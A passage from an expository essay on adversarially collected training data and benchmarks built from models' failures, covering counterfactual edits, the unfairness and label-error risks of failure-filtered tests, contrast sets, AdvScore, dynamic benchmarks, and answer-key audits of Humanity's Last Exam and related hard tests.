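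These are large gains, but it is hard to say what caused them. Training on the first round's entries raised the F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless entries, from 54 to 66 on the second round's test, but it did not help on the tests from the third and fourth rounds. On the fourth round's test, the score stayed at 61 after training on the first round's entries, rose to 75 when the researchers added the second round's, and reached only 76 with the third round's.

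In the second round, annotators began to make pairs of texts by editing, and they received a list of weaknesses to aim at, some of which HateCheck also tests. The researchers also repeated that round's entries 100 times in the training data, so they made up roughly 60% of it. No comparison group wrote entries without a model, so an equally large set of carefully written ordinary examples might have worked as well.

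The straight line would have failed with such an imbalance, but this model apparently didn't, at least on HateCheck, where the final version classified about 95% of hateful cases and 93% of harmless ones correctly. There was a sign of distortion after the first round, in which 65% of the entries were hateful. The new model recognised 91% of the hateful cases in HateCheck but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than its predecessor. Later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how the models did on a random sample of web pages or posts, where nearly everything is harmless and a small rise in false alarms would matter a great deal.

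### Editing a case until its label changes

The paired edits in that project follow a method called counterfactual augmentation. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker took a review that described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10, and made it positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The edits were meant to show which words determine the label. The workers did not see a model, so the edited reviews were not selected for fooling one.

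The method works by breaking accidental links between words and labels. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative. A model can learn that "horror" suggests a negative review, even though the genre isn't what makes the review negative. Editors have no reason to change the word when they reverse a review's verdict, so their edits add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews that contain it. "Horror" now appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and no longer predicts the label. In the study, a simple model relied on words such as "horror" and "romantic" until the researchers combined the original reviews with the edited ones.

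The table gives the accuracy of BERT when trained on 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half edits.

| Test | Originals only | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Training on the edits lowered BERT's score on ordinary film reviews by less than two points and raised it by about four or five on the out-of-domain tests in the last three rows. Across five kinds of model and these three tests, the edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is better evidence of wider benefits than either experiment with a target model provides. Each edit comes with an original on the same subject and in nearly the same words, so the training set doesn't drift towards unusual topics or question types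 as it can when people try to fool a model.

The comparison uses equal numbers of reviews, but the originals already had labels, while each edit cost $0.65 and took a worker about five minutes. BERT trained on 19,000 originals reached 93.2% accuracy on ordinary film reviews, and adding 1,700 edits did not change that. The edits raised its accuracy on edited reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%, but the researchers don't report out-of-domain results for this larger training set. Training with edits reduced accuracy on ordinary cases more in natural language inference, where it was about four points lower than after training on the same number of originals.

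Programs can now write such counterparts too. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model rewrite reviews more freely than small edits allow, changing the sentiment but keeping some resemblance to the original. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on the original kind of review and on text from other domains, and in some settings it worked better than training on people's edits. The rewrites used more varied language than small edits, which tend to be simple and repetitive.

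### When hard cases do harm

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the difficult examples and so could usually tell whether they made sense. A program that ranks examples by difficulty can't check this. Karamcheti and colleagues investigated why active learning failed on questions about pictures. They tested eight methods with five models on four datasets. None of the methods was consistently better than choosing questions at random, and some were worse.

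The reason was that the models could not learn 25–30% of the questions. A program that selects questions by uncertainty picks these first, because a model that can't read is uncertain about every question that involves reading. Labelling them doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the program keeps selecting more until they begin to run out. Methods that select for variety also favoured these questions, because they differed from what the models had already learned. Random selection picked them only in proportion to their number.

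To check this explanation, Karamcheti and colleagues removed the questions that the models had learned least well and ran the experiment again. When they removed half of the pool, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. When they removed a quarter or a tenth, the advantage was smaller. This confirms the explanation, but the method isn't a practical solution because finding the questions to remove required training a model on the whole labelled pool.

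A person who knows that a model can't read could easily skip these questions. But someone who earns a bonus for every error has an incentive to include them, because the model will always get them wrong. To get useful training data from such a person, a developer would have to explain which errors the model can't learn from, or pay nothing for those errors.

Something similar can happen when developers train a language model on preferences. The training data are pairs of responses to the same request, marked to show which is better, and the model learns to favour the better one. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), a program ranked such pairs by how badly a model did on them when it hadn't been trained on them. Training on the most difficult pairs lowered the models' win rate, which is how often a judge prefers their responses to a competitor's, by 9.4%. The result comes from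 four models and one dataset. Difficulty depends on the model, so a pair that harms one model may help a more capable one, and developers can't use the same list of "too hard" pairs for every model.

### Difficult problems for reasoning models

Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, trained language models to reason using very small sets of difficult questions, about 1,000 for s1 and 800 for LIMO. Programs did much of the selection, although people often call such sets hand-picked. For s1, researchers gathered about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and dropped those that either of two language models could already answer. One of the two was the model they meant to train. From the rest, a program drew questions across many subjects, favouring those with long worked solutions. Most of the final 1,000 were therefore counterexamples in the sense used here, though a program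 had found them. LIMO also used language models to remove problems that were too easy.

Training on the 1,000 questions worked better than training on 1,000 random ones and nearly as well as training on all 59,000. But a model trained only on the questions with the longest solutions, a rough sign of difficulty, did no better on a mathematics competition than one trained on random questions. The competition had only 30 problems, but the result agrees with other evidence that a good training set needs variety as well as difficulty.

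These models learned from complete solutions written by a stronger model, so they could learn from a question even if they had no chance of solving it themselves. Reinforcement learning is different. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version, the model learns only from differences between its attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. With $n$ independent attempts and a probability $p$ of solving the problem each time, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

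$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance that eight attempts are mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

A model is most likely to learn from problems that it solves about half the time. Training on a counterexample that it fails every time uses computing time and teaches it nothing. DAPO, a training method published in 2025, discards any problem that the model solves in all of its attempts or in none. This also removes many problems whose stored answer is wrong, because correct solutions to them are marked as failures.

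A program is well suited to choosing problems by the model's success rate, because it can run the model to measure that rate and repeat the measurement as the model improves. People can't easily guess whether a model will solve a problem one time in two or one time in 1,000. They can still contribute kinds of problems that the collection lacks, and they can write solutions for the model to learn from when it never solves a problem itself.

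## Do tests built from a model's failures measure ability fairly?

Developers can also turn the questions a model fails into a test. Such a test is hard by design, which is attractive once the best models answer nearly every question on an ordinary test correctly. Bowman and Dahl explain in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that easy tests are expensive because they need many more questions to detect a comparable improvement. A few thousand questions are enough to tell a model with 81% accuracy from one with 80%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, one in 20, but by their estimate it takes about 100 times as many questions to detect. (A standard formula for comparing two separate samples gives about 12 times.) Half a million questions with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

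A few hundred hard questions could measure ability as well as a larger test, at much lower cost, if they were hard for models in general. But if a developer picks questions because one model fails them, the selection affects that model's score differently from every other model's.

### Equally good models with unequal scores

Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, and 100 of those questions are the same for both. Both models are right 80% of the time. A developer builds a test from A's 200 failures. A scores 0%, while B fails only the 100 shared questions and scores 50%. If the developer had used B's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

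A worse model can even score higher than B. Suppose model C fails 300 of the 1,000 questions, 100 more than B, but only 80 of those are among the 200 on the test. C scores 60%, ten points more than B, because the test leaves out the other 220 questions it fails, which A answers correctly. Bowman and Dahl warn that this rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better". For instance, a team could avoid the texts that the target model trained on, so that its own model makes different mistakes.

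The test also leaves out whatever the target model already does well. For example, the questions that BERT got wrong rarely began with "when", so a model that is very bad at dates would lose few points on a test made of those questions.

### How wrong answer keys take over a test

Next, suppose that each of the 1,000 questions has two possible answers and that the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. A model that is right 95% of the time fails about 49 of the 980 questions with a correct key. It also answers about 19 of the other 20 correctly, but these answers count as failures because they don't match the key. If the developer keeps every question the model seems to fail, the test has about 68 questions, and about 28% of them have a wrong key.

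| How often the model is right | Real failures | Right answers marked as failures | Share of the test with a wrong key | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 196 | 16 | 8% | 92% |
| 95% | 49 | 19 | 28% | 72% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 19.8 | 67% | 33% |

As models improve, real failures become rarer, but the wrong answer keys remain. In the last row, guessing by coin toss would score 50% on average, more than the 33% scored by a model that is always right.

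If human checkers remove nine out of ten wrong keys, the share of wrong keys in the last row falls from 67% to 17%. That is still more than eight times the 2% in the original collection, so a test built from a very good model's failures needs much more careful checking than an ordinary one.

### What happened to 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for such effects in four existing test sets, two for natural language inference and two with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They used AFLite to filter out the easy cases, using embeddings from one language model at a time, for 18 models in total. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered test.

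Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored 80–90% on the full version of MNLI, an inference test. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%. Scores on the multiple-choice tests fell less. The weakest models sometimes did slightly better as the filtering model became stronger, perhaps because a strong filter removes some of the questions that only weak models find hard.

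The ranking of the 18 models also depended on which model was used to filter the test. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with the same base model that they were evaluating, that model almost always dropped several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom, and no model rose. A had the same disadvantage in the example, although here the researchers had trained the evaluated copy separately from the one used for filtering.

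Some of the other changes in rank may be noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. Eighteen models spread over ten points are only about 0.6 points apart on average, while chance alone typically moves a score of 40% by about 1.5 points on a test of 1,000 questions. But noise would have moved some models up in rank on the tests they were used to filter, and none moved up.

Five people had labelled each example in the two inference tests, so Phang and colleagues could also check how much the labellers agreed. The stronger the filtering model, the less the labellers agreed on the examples that survived. They agreed strongly on the examples that AFLite removed in its first pass, whichever model did the filtering. Low agreement can mean that an example is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the study doesn't separate these causes. In each case, a single "correct" label is a poor basis for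 comparing models. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

The evidence about tests that people write against a model was more limited. On rounds 2 and 3 of *Adversarial NLI*, most of the 18 models scored no better than chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-large, the kind of model that the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions written against three different models, all the models did worse on the questions written against stronger targets. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets, so the size of the disadvantage of being a target is uncertain.

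In a workshop abstract with the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) add results for TextFooler, the program that swaps words for synonyms. TextFooler also made tests harder, especially when it attacked a stronger model. They conclude that rankings on adversarial tests can be unstable and depend heavily on the choice of target model.

### Diagnosing a weakness or ranking models

Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to cover the full range of skills that the task requires, have reliable labels, contain enough questions to detect real differences between models, and discourage models with harmful social biases. Collecting a model's failures guarantees only that the questions are hard for that model. It can reduce coverage, and the calculations above show that it can also make the labels less reliable.

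Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, adds that absolute scores on tests built from a model's failures give no information about its ability. If a model makes any mistakes, somebody can build a test on which it scores zero. Somebody could also build such a test for a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority on matters of judgment. In the first round of *DynaSent* (2020), a collection of texts labelled by sentiment, 666 of 1,280 workers disagreed with the majority label at least once. Each of them would score zero on a test made from their own disagreements.

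Some researchers misread scores on these tests. Bowman found papers that cited *Adversarial NLI* without mentioning that the people who wrote its examples were trying to fool a model. One of these papers used the results to claim that language models ignore negation.

Defenders of adversarial tests can reply that the tests are meant to diagnose weaknesses. Kiela and colleagues argue that evaluation should not be reduced to a single number, and that letting other people probe a model reveals failures that can be fixed in later models. Bowman agrees that the tests are useful for understanding the limits of existing models and training data. One confirmed failure shows that a model can make a certain mistake, even if the test doesn't measure how often the model makes it.

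This defends the method well, but not every use of it. Nie and colleagues meant *Adversarial NLI* to measure progress, even for models not yet built. A diagnosis also goes out of date. In 2017, researchers used a program to alter reading-comprehension examples, and the best system they studied scored 39 on one version of the altered test. By 2019 another model scored 69 on it, but Bowman found later papers citing the 2017 result as if it described current models.

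Bowman and Dahl see a place for adversarial competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several models. Researchers would hold these occasionally and use an ordinary benchmark in between. This is fairer than testing every model on one model's failures, because researchers search for each model's failures separately. The search times in Redwood Research's experiment are one such measure.

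### Choosing questions with several models

Using more than one target model can make the test fair between those models, but it still favours models that had no part in choosing the questions. In the example, the developer could keep all 300 questions that A, B or both fail. A and B would then each score 33%. Another model that is also right 80% of the time might fail only 60 of these questions and score 80%.

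The developer could instead keep only questions that both models fail, but then a larger share of the kept questions would have wrong keys. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time and the two share half of their errors. Of the 1,000 questions with 20 wrong keys, both models would appear to fail about 43, and 43% of those would have a wrong key, compared with 28% when filtering with one model. Phang and colleagues expected that combining different filtering models could make rankings more stable, but not that it would stop the filter from favouring examples on which people disagree.

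Selecting questions on which models disagree doesn't require the answer key. Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) used this method for part of the selection in *CoverBench*, a benchmark of 733 claims that a model has to judge as correct or incorrect according to a long document. They looked for claims on which two language models, Mixtral and Starling, gave different answers, because simply picking models' mistakes would have raised the share of wrong labels. When the two models disagree, one of them must be right, even if the label is wrong. In the last example, the two models disagree on about 50 of the 1,000 questions, and only about one of those has a wrong key, which is the same 2% as in the whole collection.

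The method discards every question that both models fail, though these may be the most useful ones for measuring progress. It also lowers the scores of the models used to select the questions. When the two models disagree on a two-answer question, exactly one is right, so their scores on such questions add up to 100%. Two equally good models therefore each score 50%, no matter how good they are.

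In a further selection step, Jacovi and colleagues showed both models the claims without the documents and picked the claims that both judged wrongly. A model can't verify a claim without the document, so a right answer would have to come from luck, a clue in the wording or a memory of the dataset. This step uses the answer key, but wrong labels should have little effect on it as long as the models are only guessing.

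The table compares the final selection with a random sample of the same size. Scores are F1 averaged over true and false claims, and guessing would score 50.

| Model | Random sample | Selected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (used for selection) | 59.6 | 49.0 |
| Starling (used for selection) | 58.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.8 | 54.5 |
| Yi 1.5 | 61.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.8 | 62.1 |

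Mixtral and Starling, the models used to select the claims, both scored close to 50, as expected from the arithmetic. Mixtral was ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on the random sample but more than five points behind it on the selected claims. Jacovi and colleagues mark the selecting models' scores as unreliable. The other four models lost three to seven points and stayed in nearly the same order. Selection by disagreement therefore deals with wrong answer keys, but researchers should leave the selecting models out of the ranking.

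### Contrast sets

Researchers can also make a test harder without using any model's output. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to existing test questions that usually changed the correct answer. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other was true of a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", made the sentence false. The original question and its variants form a contrast set. These edits resemble the edits to film reviews in the previous section, but their purpose is testing.

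Gardner and colleagues edited questions from ten datasets this way. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000. Models did worse on the edited questions in all ten datasets. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody answering questions they had edited. Some datasets use a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Model, original questions | Model, edited questions | People, original questions | People, edited questions |
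|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a word refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On film reviews, people did about equally well on both versions of the test, so the model's drop of almost ten points shows a real weakness. On Quoref, people's scores fell by nearly seven points, so up to about half of the model's 15-point drop may come from questions that are harder or less clear.

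Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every question correctly. For the photographs, accuracy was 76.4% on the original questions and 61.1% on the edited ones, but consistency was 30.1%. Much of this drop comes from requiring every answer in a set to be correct. A set contains about three questions on average, so a model with these accuracies and independent errors would get everything right in about 27% of sets.

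One test of a program that analyses grammar measured consistency, meaning whether the program got both sentences in a pair right. In "I attach a paper on gas storage value modeling", the phrase beginning with "on" belongs to "paper". In "I attach a paper on my own initiative", it belongs to "attach". The program got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs, although it scored 95.7% on a standard test of grammatical analysis. It almost never changed its answer when the end of the sentence changed. An ordinary test might never show this, because it rarely contains two sentences that differ only in this way.

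Contrast sets don't put a particular model at a disadvantage by design, since no model takes part in the editing. Experts may still target weaknesses they have seen in existing models, so Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the sets before a dataset's release. They also warn that the sets can only reveal faults. A model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of. Bowman and Dahl consider expert additions of this kind promising but don't want experts to write whole benchmarks, because experts tend to favour the phenomena they already study.

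### Checking that people can answer the questions

A test meant to expose the weaknesses of models should contain questions that people can answer and models can't. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), Sung, Gor and colleagues propose a score called AdvScore that measures this. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. From a record of who answered which questions correctly, the method estimates each participant's skill $\beta$ and two properties of each question: its difficulty $\theta$ and its discriminability $\gamma$, which is how strongly success depends on skill. The chance of a correct answer is

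$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\beta - \theta)}}.$$

A participant whose skill equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If $\gamma$ is near 0, everyone's chance is about 50%, regardless of skill. Sung and colleagues expect this pattern for an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi.

The AdvScore of a question is

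$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa).$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance that a typical skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a typical skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. $\delta$ lowers the score if the best human participants' chances of answering correctly differ widely, and $\kappa$ raises it for questions that separate strong participants from weak ones. The definition of $\kappa$ simplifies to $1 - e^{-\gamma}$.

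Suppose $\gamma = 1$, the person's skill is 0.5 above the question's difficulty, and the model's is 0.5 below it. Their chances of answering correctly are 62% and 38%, so $\mu$ is about 0.24. With $\delta = 0.1$, the question scores about 0.36. If $\gamma$ is 0, both have a 50% chance and the question scores 0. A question with a wrong answer key should also score low, because skilled people and good models will both be marked wrong.

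Sung and colleagues intended $\delta$ to penalise ambiguous questions, but it seems poorly suited to this. They calculate $\delta$ from the formula's predicted chances. If $\gamma$ is near 0, the formula predicts about 50% for every expert, so $\delta$ is also near 0. The protection against ambiguity must therefore come mostly from $\mu$.

They compared four datasets using answers from people and ten models. AdvQA, which trivia experts had written for this project, had an average AdvScore of 0.31. One of its questions asked for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia". TrickMe, the trivia experts' questions from 2019, scored 0.13. FM2, a collection of claims for fact-checking, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, whose questions combine two facts, scored −0.21. A negative score means models now do better than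 people. TrickMe had the highest score with the models of 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have been below zero since 2022. AdvScore can show when a test has stopped being especially hard for models, although the newest models compared here date from 2024.

The ranking of the datasets is less convincing because it also depends on who answered the questions. Teams of trivia experts and crowd workers answered AdvQA, but only crowd workers answered Bamboogle. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person wrote "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. Bamboogle might score higher if trivia experts had answered it too. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that AdvScore is also expensive because it requires skilled people.

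### How far can repeated rounds drive progress?

If a test becomes too easy, its organisers can ask people to find the errors of newer models, as on Dynabench. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied how much this can improve models under ideal conditions. In each round, developers train a model that is wrong on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the current data. People then find all of the model's errors. The data for the next round combine the original data and the errors of every model so far, in equal parts. After the last round, the models vote on each case.

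If training were perfect ($\epsilon = 0$), no model would repeat an earlier model's error. Three models would then be enough, because at most one of them could be wrong about any case.

If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the first model is wrong on at most 1% of cases, and these errors make up half of the data for the second round. The second model is wrong on at most 1% of that data, which means it is wrong on at most 2% of the first model's errors. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.02% of all cases. Adding the same kind of limit for the other two pairs shows that the vote of three models is wrong on at most 0.11%. In general, three rounds reduce the error from the order of $\epsilon$ to the order of $\epsilon^2$, provided that the original data are similar enough to the cases the model will face.

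More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues construct problems in which the vote's error can stay at $\epsilon^2/8$ or more, regardless of the number of rounds or the weight of each model's vote. For $\epsilon$ = 1%, that is about 0.001%. The obstacle is forgetting, in which each new model may make mistakes on cases that earlier models got right.

This is a worst case, so they also ran simulations with small photographs and with sentence pairs. They used only examples that an existing model had already classified correctly, so an error of zero was possible in principle. A program stood in for the people by giving more weight to examples the latest model got wrong. The vote's error fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

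These results need not conflict with the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, in which accuracy kept rising over 20 rounds of writing. Their workers wrote only 550 statements per round, far from enough to cover all of a model's errors, so 20 rounds in the experiment may correspond to far fewer in the theory.

A more elaborate design reduces the error to the order of $\epsilon^3$ in nine rounds of training. Organisers run three rounds, combine the models by a vote and collect the combined model's errors. They repeat this twice, each time adding the errors collected so far to the starting data, and then take a final vote among the three combined models. Shirali and colleagues had hoped for $\epsilon^4$, but they prove that this design can't guarantee it.

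Bad labels do more damage. If a share of cases larger than $\epsilon$ has random labels, no model can learn them, so people keep reporting them as errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that such cases soon make up a substantial part of the data, however rare they were at the start. Models trained on these data may do unexpectedly badly on correctly labeled cases.

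## Can people still write questions that the strongest models fail?

The crowd workers who wrote examples to fool RoBERTa models in 2019 needed no special knowledge. They could read a short passage at least as well as the model, so they could usually tell when it was wrong. As language models improved, fewer people could spot their mistakes, and researchers turned to specialists.

An early example is GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers held doctorates or were working towards them. Other experts in the same field then answered each question, as did non-experts with similar training in a different field. The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, even though the non-experts could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. The gap between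 the two groups shows that the questions require expertise, and the experts' answers provide a check on the answer key, regardless of which questions a particular model fails.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI used models' failures to select questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which they released in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 specialists from over 500 institutions wrote questions for it, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The questions cover more than 100 subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

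A question had to pass four steps:

1. The writer submitted the question with a short answer that software could check, or with at least five options, and a detailed solution.
2. Several models tried to answer it. For text questions these were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of OpenAI's o1. A short-answer question had to defeat all of them, while a multiple-choice question could let one model through, because that model might have guessed.
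3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees scored the question and suggested improvements.
4. The organisers and reviewers they had trained chose the final questions.

The writers made over 70,000 attempts, and roughly one in five (about 13,000) produced a question that the models failed. The public test has 2,500 questions, about one for every 28 attempts, and the organisers kept others private.

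The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. This averages $200 per public question, compared with about $1.00 per example in *Adversarial NLI*, but at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won no prize. Their writers could become co-authors of the paper, which may have mattered more to academics than a small chance of $500.

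The third step was the weak point, so the writers' answers were tested much less thoroughly than the models' failures. The instructions estimated three to five minutes per review, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take them more than five. At that pace, reviewing 13,000 questions once takes about 650 to 1,100 hours. Solving them all would have taken many times longer, and few reviewers would have known enough to do it.

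The model o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text questions of the finished exam, the best result among the models that Phan and colleagues tested. It had not been used to select the questions. The best model that had been used, o1, scored 7.8% on the same text questions. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores above zero to randomness, since a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time.

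### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

FrontierMath is narrower and requires more of its writers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes it as hundreds of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The problems are unpublished, so models are less likely to have learned the answers in training, although Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* notes that OpenAI, whose models are tested on it, supports the project.

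The ARC-AGI tests instead use tasks that need no expertise. In the puzzles of *ARC-AGI-1*, from 2019, the solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation and has to work out the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for one of these puzzles, and about 300 seconds for one from the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. The designers tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every task could be solved.

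According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), about 75% of individual participants solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. If three people try a task independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. So a claim that people solve 100% of these tasks is about a group, and comparing it with a single attempt by a model makes people look somewhat better than they are.

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the puzzles became small games. The player must find out by trial what the actions do and what the goal is. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the design aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Another stated hope is to compare how many actions people and models need, because a player who understands a game wastes few moves.

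Games of this kind avoid HLE's main weakness, which is the need to trust an expert's answer. Software can record whether a player has finished a level, and a person who finishes it has shown that the level can be finished.

### How long did the tests stay hard?

| Test | Best early score | Best score by September 2026 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, text questions | 13.4% | 61.4% | about 20 months |
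| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | about 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | 62.7% | about 6 months |

HLE's early score comes from Phan and colleagues. Both FrontierMath figures are in QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The first is a July 2025 score on Tier 4's original 50 problems, and the second is GPT-6 Astra's score on a corrected set of 43. The corrections explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original problems had errors, as in FrontierMath as a whole, and the early model solved only problems without errors, excluding the flawed ones would raise its score from 5% to about 9%. Astra later solved the last problem that no model had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

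The April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best leading model scored 0.50% on the benchmark at the time of release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The GPT-6 Astra score is for the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to a model and passes back its moves. The model scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. Only the 62.7% score allows a fair comparison with other models, but the 99.9% score suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of the game rather than understanding it.

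An earlier paper, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), reported a similar result. Its program, which has no prior training, explores a preview version of the games systematically and keeps a map of the states it has visited. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. The games were hard for language models, but a fairly simple search could solve many of the levels. A developer who saw only the language models' scores could easily have concluded that the games needed a kind of intelligence that no program had.

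### What checkers found in the hard questions

A test that keeps only the questions models fail will include some with wrong answer keys as well as genuinely hard questions, and HLE's reviewers had little time to catch the errors. Several groups have since checked parts of the exam.

The organisers audited two samples of 200 questions, using the first to find and fix common faults. They later had experts review a set on biology, chemistry and health in response to FutureHouse, a company that builds software for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse had used its own software and human experts to compare chemistry and biology answers with published research. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* gives the main result of that comparison, and Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that it covered 321 text questions. *The Answer Is Not the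 Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 short-answer physics questions that require several steps of reasoning. In the broadest check, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by models and a final decision by their own experts.

| Who checked | Which questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | sample of 200 from all subjects | experts disputed 15.4% |
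| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | experts disputed about 18% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | research contradicted about 29% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16 answers wrong or physically impossible |
| Zhai and colleagues | all 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 undecided |

The rates differ partly because the checkers counted different things. FutureHouse counted an answer as bad if peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with it. It found support for about half of the answers, and the verdict on the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. Phan and colleagues let the writers reply to objections and consulted several reviewers. On the same health-related subset, they would have reported 25% instead of 18% if a single reviewer's objection had been enough.

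The objection to relying on one reviewer is reasonable, because some questions depend on a decades-old paper that most reviewers don't know, or on unpublished laboratory experience. But if only the question's writer can confirm the answer, a model's disagreement with it is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

FutureHouse blamed the high rate of wrong answers on the incentives behind the exam. Writers had to submit questions that models failed, and models very reliably fail a question whose official answer is wrong but looks plausible to a reviewer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to the few minutes that experts spent on each question.

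Zhai and colleagues' 1,143 revisions do not mean that 46% of the questions had a wrong answer. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. Their results allow a rough estimate of the rest. They tested models on the text questions before and after revision, and separately on those whose statement or answer had changed:

| Model | All text questions, before | All, after | Changed questions, before | Changed, after |
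|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

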